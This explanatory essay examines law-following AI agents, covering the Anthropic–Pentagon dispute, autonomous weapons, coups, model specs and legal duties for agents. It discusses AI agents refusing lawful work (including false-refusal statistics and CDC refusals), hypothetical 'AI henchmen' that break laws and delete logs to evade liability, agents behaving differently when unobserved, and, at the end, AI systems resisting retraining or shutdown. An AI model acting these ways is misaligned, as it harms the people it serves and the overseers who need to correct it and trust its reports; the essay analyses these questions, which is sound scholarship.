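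US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

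On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

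Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the statute before her. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim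 of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

The case is ongoing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

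### A contract term and an agent's refusal

A contract clause that permits "any lawful use" restricts the customer but, unlike law-following AI, does not make the AI refuse illegal orders. If an officer orders Claude to carry out illegal surveillance, the department has exceeded its permission, but Claude might still carry out the order. Anthropic could complain of a breach if it found out. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, and the department's own lawyers make the initial decision about what is lawful.

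Anthropic's two bans worked in the same way, although they also covered some lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. It had no way to stop military operations, although Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over them.

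A law-following agent itself refuses an illegal order, whatever the contract says. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which gives some idea of what a refusal is like for a customer. Those refusals seem to have been mistaken, since Anthropic worked with the agency to eliminate them.

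An agent that refused only unlawful orders would, in principle, give the department everything that an "any lawful use" clause promises. The most reasonable complaint against Anthropic, that a vendor should not keep control over lawful military uses, would then no longer apply. Thayer (2026) makes this complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, but accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business.

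The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still cause trouble for the supplier of such an agent. Anthropic had argued that the statute is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority required no bad motive and considered "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor now becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

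An agent's refusal can interrupt an operation more abruptly than a contract clause can. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at oral argument in May. A defence secretary could argue on these grounds that an agent trained to refuse orders is itself a supply chain risk. The supplier would reply that the department was never entitled to the illegal act. The supplier's argument is better when the order is plainly illegal, but it does not help when the agent has misread the law.

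### Autonomous weapons

Misreading the law would matter most in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to such weapons as it does to others. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This last rule is called proportionality. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains all three rules and requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts proportionality as binding custom. These duties fall on states and the people who fight for them, not on the weapon itself.

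The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies these duties to AI. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing, senior-level oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not binding, and it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, also leaves wide discretion, since it calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

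Legal scholars used to think the main obstacle was translating the law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2020 paper in which Ashley Deeks says programmers would have to encode all the applicable rules of armed conflict into the weapon. They consider this assumption out of date because language models can read those rules in plain English. They are right about translation, but proportionality would be hard to apply even for someone who had memorized the rules.

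A drone might find a truck full of artillery shells parked next to a block of flats, with four civilians probably at home. The proportionality rule prohibits a strike if the four expected deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the shells. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and no treaty sets out how to weigh one against the other. The advantage may also depend on something the drone can't observe, such as whether the guns that would fire the shells threaten an assault planned for the morning. Experienced commanders could disagree in good faith about whether the deaths would be excessive.

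This also makes training difficult. A developer can teach a model to write software by running the code and seeing whether it works. But the legality of a strike depends on what the attacker reasonably expected beforehand, so the developer can't judge it from the result alone. The strike may have been unlawful even if the flats turn out to have been empty.

Some orders are much easier to judge because no military advantage could justify them, such as orders to shoot prisoners or deliberately attack civilians. A model could learn to refuse these without being able to weigh military advantage against civilian deaths. A sensible design might have the model refuse clear crimes and leave judgements of proportionality to a human commander. But if jamming cuts a drone's link to its commander, the drone has to judge proportionality itself or abandon the attack, and armies will not always accept abandoning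 it.

### Coups and obedient staff

People ordered to do something illegal can refuse, which protects more than the immediate victim. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some may refuse. Workers outside government can also resist, which makes seizing power less profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that replacing these people with loyal AI agents would seriously weaken this safeguard.

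O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan illustrate the point with a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which a president orders the Navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and could go to prison if they didn't. A team of AI agents trained only to be loyal might carry out the order.

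This is a good reason to worry about obedient agents, but it is less clear how much law-following would help. A leader who controls the agents may be able to retrain or replace them. Leaders can also replace generals, but finding thousands of compliant officers takes time and attracts attention, whereas installing a different model across an army might take days. Law-following design therefore protects against a coup only if changing the agents requires the consent of people who might refuse. The protection also weakens if the law changes. A leader who first obtains emergency powers from a frightened legislature could give many of his orders legally.

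### Keeping agents out, and the veto objection

O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of the simpler option of keeping agents out of such roles, though they do not reject it outright. They argue that competent agents could improve public services, and that governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones in the private sector because unaided humans will not keep up. They add that a government that doesn't use agents may fall behind foreign rivals.

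These reasons are much stronger for some jobs than for others. Military planners have to consider rivals, but no foreign power gains if Alabama keeps human wardens. A legislature could reasonably forbid AI wardens while allowing agents that process passport renewals. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan draw a similar line for their own proposal, insisting on law-following agents for coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment but seeing little need for them in designing national park leaflets. Congress could require agents in the sensitive roles to pass a test before it funds them.

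The main objection to law-following agents in government is that they could obstruct elected leaders. Voters can choose and remove a president, but not the company that trained the agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as unresolved the related constitutional question of whether a statute requiring such agents would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it would not, but want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to presidential power.

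No leader has a right to have illegal orders obeyed, but in practice agents that refuse illegal orders will also refuse some lawful ones by mistake. Suppose an agency's agents receive a million orders a year, of which ten are illegal, and wrongly refuse one lawful order in a thousand. They will refuse about 1,000 lawful orders and at most ten illegal ones. An official who assumes that a refusal is a mistake will be right about 99 percent of the time, and will soon want a way to override it.

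Military law handles the same problem among humans by presuming that orders are lawful but expecting soldiers to refuse those that are manifestly illegal. Applying this standard to agents would reduce false refusals but let some disguised crimes through. The agent that writes the forged note in the prison can easily recognise that it is wrong, but an agent that merely received the note and passed it on to the pharmacist would have no reason to object.

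If an agent refuses an order, the official can still give it to a human employee, who has to decide whether to carry it out and can go to prison for a wrong decision. Elected leaders therefore keep as much power as they had before the agency bought any agents, but only while the agency still employs enough people who know how to do the work.

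## The proposal that agents refuse illegal acts

An agent that refuses a general's unlawful order is one example of law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that serve their principals loyally, but only within the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders, so it would not send the threat in the variant of the invoice case. It also avoids illegal means of carrying out a legal order, so it would not break into the mailbox in the original case. The term "law-following AI" also refers to the policy of requiring such agents in some settings.

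### What the proposal asks for

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, though they have not settled on a list. They don't insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They think the case for a legal requirement is strongest when an agent exercises government power or does other high-stakes work, and they are unsure when the law should require the same of other agents, such as the invoice firm's. They also leave existing liability rules alone, so the debtor could still sue.

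The proposal would let an agent take some legal risk. An agent that collects debts would hardly send anything if it took none, because few of a debt collector's actions are certainly lawful. For example, one judge might treat a reminder copied to the debtor's biggest customer as harassment, and another might not.

A developer could allow for this risk with a penalty or a cutoff. With a penalty, the agent might count each act as costing $1 million times the probability that it is illegal. An act with a 20 percent chance of being illegal would count as costing $200,000, and the agent would go ahead if its principal gained more than that. With a cutoff, the agent would discard every option with, say, more than a 5 percent chance of being illegal, and choose the best of the rest. O'Keefe's first sketch of the idea, in 2022, was closer to a penalty. A reader suggested a cutoff instead, like a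 chess program that evaluates only legal moves. The 2025 article calls the law a "side constraint" on the agent's loyalty, which fits the cutoff better, because under a penalty a large enough gain would justify any crime.

An AI henchman, the opposite of a law-following agent, is willing to break the law for its principal. It may still obey the law most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to make better accomplices than humans, because an AI would have no selfish reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence and would lack the impulsiveness common among human offenders.

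O'Keefe and colleagues also expect people to buy agents that are willing to break the law. Most customers would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt somebody, but many might not mind if it broke a few minor laws. Every legal limit makes an agent somewhat less useful to its principal, so a developer that voluntarily imposes such limits may lose business to one that doesn't. Some firms will pay for an agent that keeps them out of court, but the firms most willing to break the law are the least likely to choose one.

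### From coded rules to written law

The idea of building obedience into machines is much older than language models. Isaac Asimov introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to harm a human, and many of his stories are about how the laws go wrong. Legal scholars were discussing the responsibility of "intelligent artifacts" by 1992. In a 2011 book on the legal theory of autonomous artificial agents, Samir Chopra and Laurence White discussed a self-driving car that obeys traffic laws, and giving such agents "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their basic drives.

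Many scholars shared Ashley Deeks's assumption that programmers would have to translate each law into code. A speed limit is easy to translate because the car only has to compare two numbers. A duty to drive with reasonable care is much harder because nobody can list everything a careful driver would do. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey raised a similar problem about court orders in 2019. A judge can order a robot not to take race into account, but somebody must turn that order into instructions the robot can execute. These were good objections to the software of the time. A programmer could perhaps have coded the traffic rules, but not the whole criminal law, much of which an invoicing agent can break.

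In his 2022 posts, written while he worked at OpenAI, O'Keefe defined a law-following system as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human rules, whether or not its principal wants it to. In his sketch, an agent unsure about an act would consult a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer or another AI system. The Counselor would estimate how a fair tribunal that knew all the facts would rule. The tribunal's full knowledge matters because an agent that only wanted to avoid losing in court could destroy the evidence. In one of the posts, he argued that lawless agents would also undermine agreements between people or states, since neither side could count on the other's agents to honour them.

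Language models removed the need to translate laws into code. They can also apply a statute to a set of facts with some reliability, and search for later amendments and court decisions. This let O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more general approach than a list of coded rules, in which agents are disposed to find out what the law requires and stay within it, including laws that nobody had in mind during training.

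### Regulation by design

O'Keefe and colleagues base part of their case on *Code: Version 2.0* (2006), by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig identifies four things that constrain behaviour: laws, social norms, markets and architecture. A town that wants drivers to slow down near a school can fine speeders, or rely on other parents to show disapproval or insurers to raise premiums. It can also build a speed bump, which is a form of architecture. The bump slows drivers even at night when no police are around, including drivers who have no money or have diplomatic immunity.

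Lessig argued that because people designed the internet, they could redesign it to prevent conduct that regulators would otherwise have to punish. O'Keefe and colleagues apply this idea to the AI agents that use the internet and call it regulation by design. If a firm tells an agent to write an illegal threat to a debtor and the agent refuses, the debtor is protected even if the firm has little to lose from being punished.

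A law-following agent is more like a driver with good habits than a road with a speed bump, because training only gives a model tendencies. Users sometimes find wording that gets around a model's training, and anyone who has a copy of the model can retrain it. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves stress that current training methods frequently fail. Design can therefore reduce crimes by agents but not eliminate them.

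Lessig also worried that regulation by code could restrict too much, particularly in copyright. Software that blocks all copying also blocks the copying the law allows. Legislators often write broad laws assuming that the police will ignore trivial violations, so an agent that refused to commit even those could be maddening to use. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that perfect enforcement is undesirable, and expect that even law-following agents may occasionally break the law.

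Proponents also claim that law-following agents would benefit people who never use one. If the state could trust privately owned agents to obey the law, it would need fewer investigators and have less reason to search their users' records. This benefit depends on the trust being justified, and a government that cut its fraud squad because developers had promised lawful agents would be taking a considerable risk.

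### Companies, governments and human agents

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law already builds some obedience into companies and governments, which are artificial actors too. Delaware, for example, lets people incorporate a company only for a "lawful" business or purpose. A court can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors violate their duty of good faith if they intentionally make the company break the law, and they must also monitor for violations by others in the company. Regulators can bar offenders from running public companies.

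The US Constitution restrains the government in a similar way. It requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" and divides power so that no single branch can easily imprison someone unlawfully. Congress can remove officials for serious misconduct and bar them from future office.

These precedents support the principle that a state may insist on lawfulness as a condition of creating a powerful new kind of actor, but they are weaker evidence that the method works. Companies with lawful charters still commit crimes, and courts rarely dissolve them. In a 2022 case about the National Rifle Association, a New York court called dissolution an extreme remedy. Directors' duties work largely because directors are people who can lose their money and careers, so a company run by software would lose much of this protection.

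Agency law is a closer comparison. A human agent must generally follow the principal's instructions, but only the lawful ones. In the variant of the invoice case, a human debt collector who refused to blackmail the debtor would not breach any duty to the firm. A court would not enforce a contractual promise to do it. If he sent the threat, he would be personally liable and could not use the firm's order as an excuse.

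These rules of agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has an independent duty to obey the law. A firm that replaces the collector with software still has an agent that follows orders, but one without that duty. It would be strange if the replacement made the firm more able to commit crimes. This is probably the best of the legal analogies, because it compares an AI agent with the person it replaces.

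### The bad man and the internal point of view

Legal philosophers have long distinguished between fearing the law and accepting it. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised readers who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about the material consequences of his actions. On one common reading, he breaks the law whenever he expects the benefit to outweigh the penalty.

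An AI henchman reasons in the same way, so it also has a reason to hide what it did. If deleting its log lowers the small firm's chance of being held liable from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost of the threat falls from $10,000 to $1,000. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the philosopher David Luban's distinction between the bad man, who pays what a court tells him to, and the "very bad man," who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs attempts to collect. They think the henchman is closer to the very bad man.

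The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a different attitude, which he called the internal point of view. People who take it use legal rules as standards for their own conduct and for judging other people's. They need not think the rules are morally right. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light because it is red, even on an empty road with no camera.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that act like this driver, but take no position on whether software can really hold such an attitude. They cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler as evidence that acceptance of the law is an important reason people obey it. If that is right, legal systems already depend heavily on an attitude that a henchman lacks, since no country has enough police to control a population of bad men.

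A careful henchman and a law-following agent would behave the same way whenever somebody was likely to be watching. They would differ only when the henchman thought it could get away with a crime, and a developer may find it hard to convince a capable agent that nobody is watching.

### Three kinds of alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave within limits that people set. Intent-alignment means that a system does what its principal intends. Value-alignment adds moral limits, usually chosen by the developer, that the principal cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term law-alignment when these limits are legal rather than moral.

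The three kinds of agent differ most when the firm gives a lawful but unkind order, such as an order to sue a debtor who is in hospital.

| Agent | "Recover the money" | "Break in and threaten him" | "Sue him while he is in hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aligned | Avoids crime if the firm would want it to | Sends the threat | Files the claim |
| Value-aligned | Almost certainly avoids the break-in | Almost certainly refuses | Depends on the developer's values |
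| Law-aligned | Avoids the break-in | Refuses | Files the claim |

O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why agents won't follow the law by default: the principal may want a crime, and the agent may not do what its principal wants. In the original case, an intent-aligned agent is safe only if the firm is honest. A firm that would rather not know how it gets its money back arguably intends the agent to use whatever works. Even an honest firm may get an agent that breaks into mailboxes, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee intent-alignment.

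O'Keefe and colleagues want to add law-alignment to intent-alignment, so that an agent follows instructions within legal limits. An agent that never broke the law but ignored its instructions would be useless. Law-alignment is also compatible with value-alignment, since a developer could build an agent that refuses both illegal acts and some lawful but cruel ones. Disagreement starts when the agent refuses something its principal has a legal right to do.

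### Whose limits?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that legal limits are more legitimate than moral ones chosen by developers, because citizens in a democracy elect the people who write the laws but not the staff of an AI company. Their main example is the image generator in Google's Gemini, which caused a controversy in early 2024. Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse, and Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. It also refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues add that studies consistently find that language models express political views closest to those of the centre left.

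O'Keefe had also argued in 2022 that law is much more completely written down than any other account of human values, and that it has procedures for settling disputes. "Extortion", for example, has a definition and a long series of court decisions about borderline cases, while a word like "harmful" in a company's guidelines has neither. Legal terms such as "reasonable care" can be vague too, but courts can rule on what they mean and legislatures can change them. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape", and people may comment on its rules, but the company decides what they are.

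Law-alignment doesn't entirely remove the developer's judgement, because somebody must choose which laws an agent follows and how much legal risk it may take. If a company trains its agent to follow property law strictly but labour law loosely, the agent still reflects the company's values, though less visibly. The argument from legitimacy is therefore much stronger when a legislature makes these choices.

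Unjust laws are a problem for the proposal. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped others escape slavery. A law-following agent of that time would have refused to buy a train ticket for a fugitive, while an agent working for a slave catcher would have had no legal reason to refuse. Civil disobedience has helped end many bad laws, and it would be harder if most practical tasks went through agents that refused to take part. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes compels people to act immorally. They could leave some laws off the list, and because their proposal tolerates legal risk, it would leave room for test cases in which somebody breaks a doubtful law to challenge it in court. Neither would have helped the fugitive, because the statute was clear and the Supreme Court upheld it.

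The problem is worse in authoritarian states, where obeying the law gives an agent no democratic legitimacy. If a ruler can rewrite the law at will, an agent aligned to law is in practice aligned to the ruler. It might still usefully refuse to help a local official take bribes, but it would help to censor newspapers if the law required it. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to democratic societies, but agents also work across borders. If a Dutch newspaper's agent wants to email a source in a country that forbids contact with foreign journalists, someone has to decide whether the agent should obey that law. A sensible decision probably depends on moral judgements about the law, which law-alignment was supposed to avoid.

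Many harmful acts are also legal. The agent in the invoice case could learn from public posts that the debtor's daughter is getting married, and have the court papers delivered at the wedding. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that immoral acts are often rightly legal, and few people would want software that blocked every unkind act. This is a fair answer for single acts, but agents can do lawful things on a scale that legislators never considered. A creditor with a thousand agents could sue over every unpaid $5. A reader of O'Keefe's 2022 posts pointed out that people can use a rule against its purpose without breaking it. For example, if a referendum needs a minimum turnout, opponents who expect to lose can make it fail by staying at home. An agent that searched the statute book for such opportunities would still be following the law, even as it defeated the law's purpose.

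Another early reply to the posts rejected law altogether as a way of expressing what people want. Legislators write laws for the technology of their own time, so if an AI system worked out how to copy a human mind onto a computer, existing law could not settle whether this was murder or medicine. Some laws, such as one that bans nearly every substance with a mental effect, are also so broad that the police must choose whom to prosecute. The critic concluded that legal limits would only worsen an AI system that already cared about human wellbeing, and would be a weak substitute for that care in one that didn't.

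O'Keefe answered that developers need not include every law, and that an agent facing an unclear case could stop and ask for a ruling. The critic then asked why anybody would need laws if that process worked, since developers could simply tell the agent not to do bad things and leave the rest to arbitrators. Laws would still help because an agent has to predict the ruling before it acts, and statutes and earlier decisions make that far easier than an instruction not to do bad things. The critic's first alternative, a system that reliably cares about human wellbeing, would be better than one that merely obeys the law, but nobody knows how to build such a system or how to show that they have built one. The relevant comparison is therefore between law and the guidelines that developers write now.

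### What developers tell their models

Frontier developers in several countries have begun publishing documents that describe how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that there is little independent guidance on writing them. Winter co-wrote both that guide and *Law-Following AI*.

In May 2023, Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, a list of principles that a model used during training to choose between possible responses. One principle was to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". This suited a chatbot because the choice was between two pieces of text.

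In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay that explains its reasons and relies much more on Claude's judgement. The essay includes the rule of law among many considerations for Claude to weigh. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave like a highly ethical professional, who follows relevant laws and does not harm outsiders on a client's behalf. That standard would cover the debtor. The essay's short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping to build weapons of mass destruction and helping somebody seize extreme power illegitimately, but not breaking the law in general. Anthropic wants Claude to support checks on power even where the law does not require them. This partly answers the objection about authoritarian states, but it relies on the company's values to do so. The constitution is therefore closer to value-alignment than to law-alignment.

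OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, treats illegality more as a fixed limit. The first version, from May 2024, said that the assistant should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the law does not require this, at least in the United States, where people may usually argue in favour of breaking a law. By February 2025, OpenAI had adopted wording that suits agents better. O'Keefe and colleagues report that it prohibited models from engaging in illegal activity, including "directly taking illegal actions".

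The version OpenAI (2025) published that October ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, businesses that build on its models, and users. No business or user can override a root rule. OpenAI described these rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophes, physically harm people, violate laws or undermine the ranking. It also said that its models did not yet fully reflect the document.

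OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values, and obeying the law is not one of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

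Law remains one of those boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version's description of root rules puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" and less on physical harm. He considers this a change for the worse, although most of the important elements remain in both versions. For the debtor it is, if anything, an improvement, because the agent in his case both exposes private information and breaks the law. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not open the debtor's mailbox may not ask another agent to do it.

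One change goes the other way. Users can now explicitly override a former root rule, the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. A firm could tell its agent not to report what else it did while recovering the money. The agent would still have to obey the root rules, but if it broke one, the firm could more easily avoid finding out.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, address customers instead of models. They state that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". Customers who break the rules may lose access, but that penalty may matter little to someone who has already collected $40,000 by extortion.

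Of the two companies' documents, the Model Spec is closer in structure to what O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because it combines faithfulness to the principal with legal limits that the principal cannot remove. But OpenAI can change it at any time, and the phrase "applicable laws" is ambiguous. Read literally, the rule might not forbid the agent to open the mailbox, because laws against unauthorised access apply only to persons. OpenAI presumably means the laws that would apply to a human who did the same thing, as in the EU code's definition of lawlessness.

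## Legal duties without personhood, and the problem of intent

If the law imposes duties only on persons, an instruction to obey "applicable laws" requires little of an AI agent. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes two ways to deal with this problem.

The easier way is to use a fiction in which an agent "breaks the law" whenever it does something that would be illegal for a human. California's SB 53 already does this in its definition of catastrophic risk. Similarly, the King of England may be immune from prosecution, but people can still call his acts lawful or unlawful. The alternative is to give agents actual legal duties, so that an agent could commit extortion in the same sense that a human debt collector could.

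O'Keefe prefers actual duties, partly because agents will probably do things that no human could. Suppose the invoice agent makes forty copies of itself, and each copy sends the debtor one polite reminder in the same minute. Asking what a human who did this would be guilty of doesn't help much, since the answer depends on whether the copies count as one sender or forty. The fiction also fails for any rule that applies only to AI agents, because a human cannot break it. These are good reasons to expect the fiction to cause problems later. But O'Keefe accepts that current agents still work in a fairly humanlike way, and the comparison with a human works well for an agent that reads a mailbox and writes a threatening email.

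### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues call an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats its acts as its own and imposes duties on it. A legal actor does not have to be a legal person, which has rights as well as duties.

The law separates rights from duties. A newborn can own a house but cannot commit burglary, and a person in a coma keeps many rights but has almost no duties. Some legal systems also protect rivers and corpses. All of these have something worth protecting but cannot reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can also have duties without rights. If an agent can read a statute and change its behaviour accordingly, a legislature can impose duties on it without deciding whether it has interests of its own.

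Suppose a legislature does this, and a court finds that the invoice agent committed extortion. The agent has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists what a court might do instead, such as disabling the agent, striking it off a register or barring it from some kinds of work. He doubts that such penalties would work well. Developers may resist building in penalties that would lose them business, and humans may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are. It is also unclear whether the threat of penalties would deter software whose motives differ from those of people and companies. The simpler problem with an ordinary invoicing agent is that the provider can disable the copy that sent the threat and start an identical one the next day.

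O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers and principals to have a matching duty to ensure that their agents follow the law, because these people create and direct a new kind of actor and may trust it with a good deal of money and responsibility. A more practical reason is that people have money and liberty to lose.

The agent's own duty still matters to the debtor. O'Keefe points out that an AI agent can only truly commit a wrong if it has a duty to breach, so giving it one would remove the obstacle to holding the firm vicariously liable. O'Keefe admits that a legislature could get the same result by extending the fiction to vicarious liability, but that would take a separate change to the law.

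Kolt is less interested in formal status. He describes a start-up whose founder uses three unsupervised agents to scrape websites for market data, search patents for product ideas and write optimistic forecasts for investors. In practice, the agents will either respect or violate the websites' terms, other people's patents and the law on fraud. Agents like these become "de facto" subjects of law, whatever their formal status. This description of what is happening doesn't show that agents should have duties, but it explains why the question has become urgent.

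### Tools, blame and fairness

Many lawyers would object that an agent is a tool, and that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could tell that somebody was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This example supports building agents that refuse crimes, but it gives no particular reason to prefer actual duties to the fiction, because a legislature that wanted retracting knives would write a law for knife makers.

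Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI also worried repeatedly that talk of "legal actors" draws attention away from developers. Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that recognising the agent as an actor describes more accurately what its developers and principals are doing, and so what they are responsible for. That is fair as long as the agent's duty is added to everyone else's. If a statute created the agent's duty and left the developer's for later, the critics would be right. Even if the law imposes both duties, a jury that hears "the agent committed extortion" may feel less need to blame anyone else.

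Workshop participants also doubted that duties without any rights could work. A court cannot fairly find a violation without hearing the agent's side, so an agent might need a lawyer, a right of appeal, and the rights that some legal defences depend on. In their report on the workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this "seems correct", though they think agents could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

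The procedural part looks manageable, because the provider and the firm have lawyers and good reason to contest a finding that costs them money. Defences are harder. A human who published one of the debtor's letters might plead freedom of speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide, a US district court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. An agent with the human's duty but not the human's defences is under a stricter law than the human, and could break that law by publishing something a journalist may publish freely.

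O'Keefe and colleagues note in a footnote that the main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and add that slave codes should not be a model for anything. Enslaved people were human beings who were denied legal protection of their interests, whereas it is an open question whether software has interests. If agents turn out to have them, the objection to duties without rights will apply to much more than legal duties, since companies own these systems and delete them at will. The same footnote includes a more practical worry from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Once agents matter economically and socially, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights, so a status designed to avoid personhood could become a step towards it. O'Keefe sees an advantage in this, because a legislature that already recognises agents can more easily add rights if it wants to.

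### Investment funds as a model

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds more respectable precedents in property and financial law. Spain has a category of entities without legal personality, which includes investment funds, communities of flat owners and estates that no heir has yet accepted. Such an entity has its own tax number, can hold assets separately from the people involved, and can be sued in its own name. An investment fund also needs the securities regulator's approval to operate. Britain's authorised unit trusts, another kind of investment fund, work similarly.

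An AI agent could take this form. Its developer would register it, act as its legal representative, and put money into a separate pool to cover fines and damages. A regulator would approve the agent before anyone used it, and again after any major retraining. The debtor could then collect $500,000 from the agent's pool even if the firm that used the agent had only $100,000.

These precedents fit AI agents less closely than they seem to, however. Human managers make an investment fund's decisions, and they read the rules and worry about their licences. Hernandez Delgado notes that claims against a British unit trust go through its manager or trustee. She also chose these models partly because the people affiliated with them are not automatically liable for their debts, which could help developers avoid liability. A developer might register an agent with $10,000 in its pool and refuse to pay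 claims beyond that amount. A legislature that used this model would have to set a minimum for the pool and keep the developer's own liability intact.

An agent also has no obvious reason to protect a pool of money it doesn't benefit from. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft idea from the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which trusted humans make enforceable contracts for an agent's benefit and promise, without any legal obligation, to pass the benefit on. This gives the agent an incentive to behave well without giving it rights, but it requires the agent to trust the humans.

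### Giving agents something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems the rights directly, so that they could make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as companies can. Salib and Goldstein are concerned about catastrophic conflict with future systems that are roughly as capable as humans, pursue somewhat different goals, and could put up a serious fight. The owner of such a system would want to retrain it or shut it down, and the system would have reason to resist. They model this as a game, with the AI's payoff listed first in each cell.

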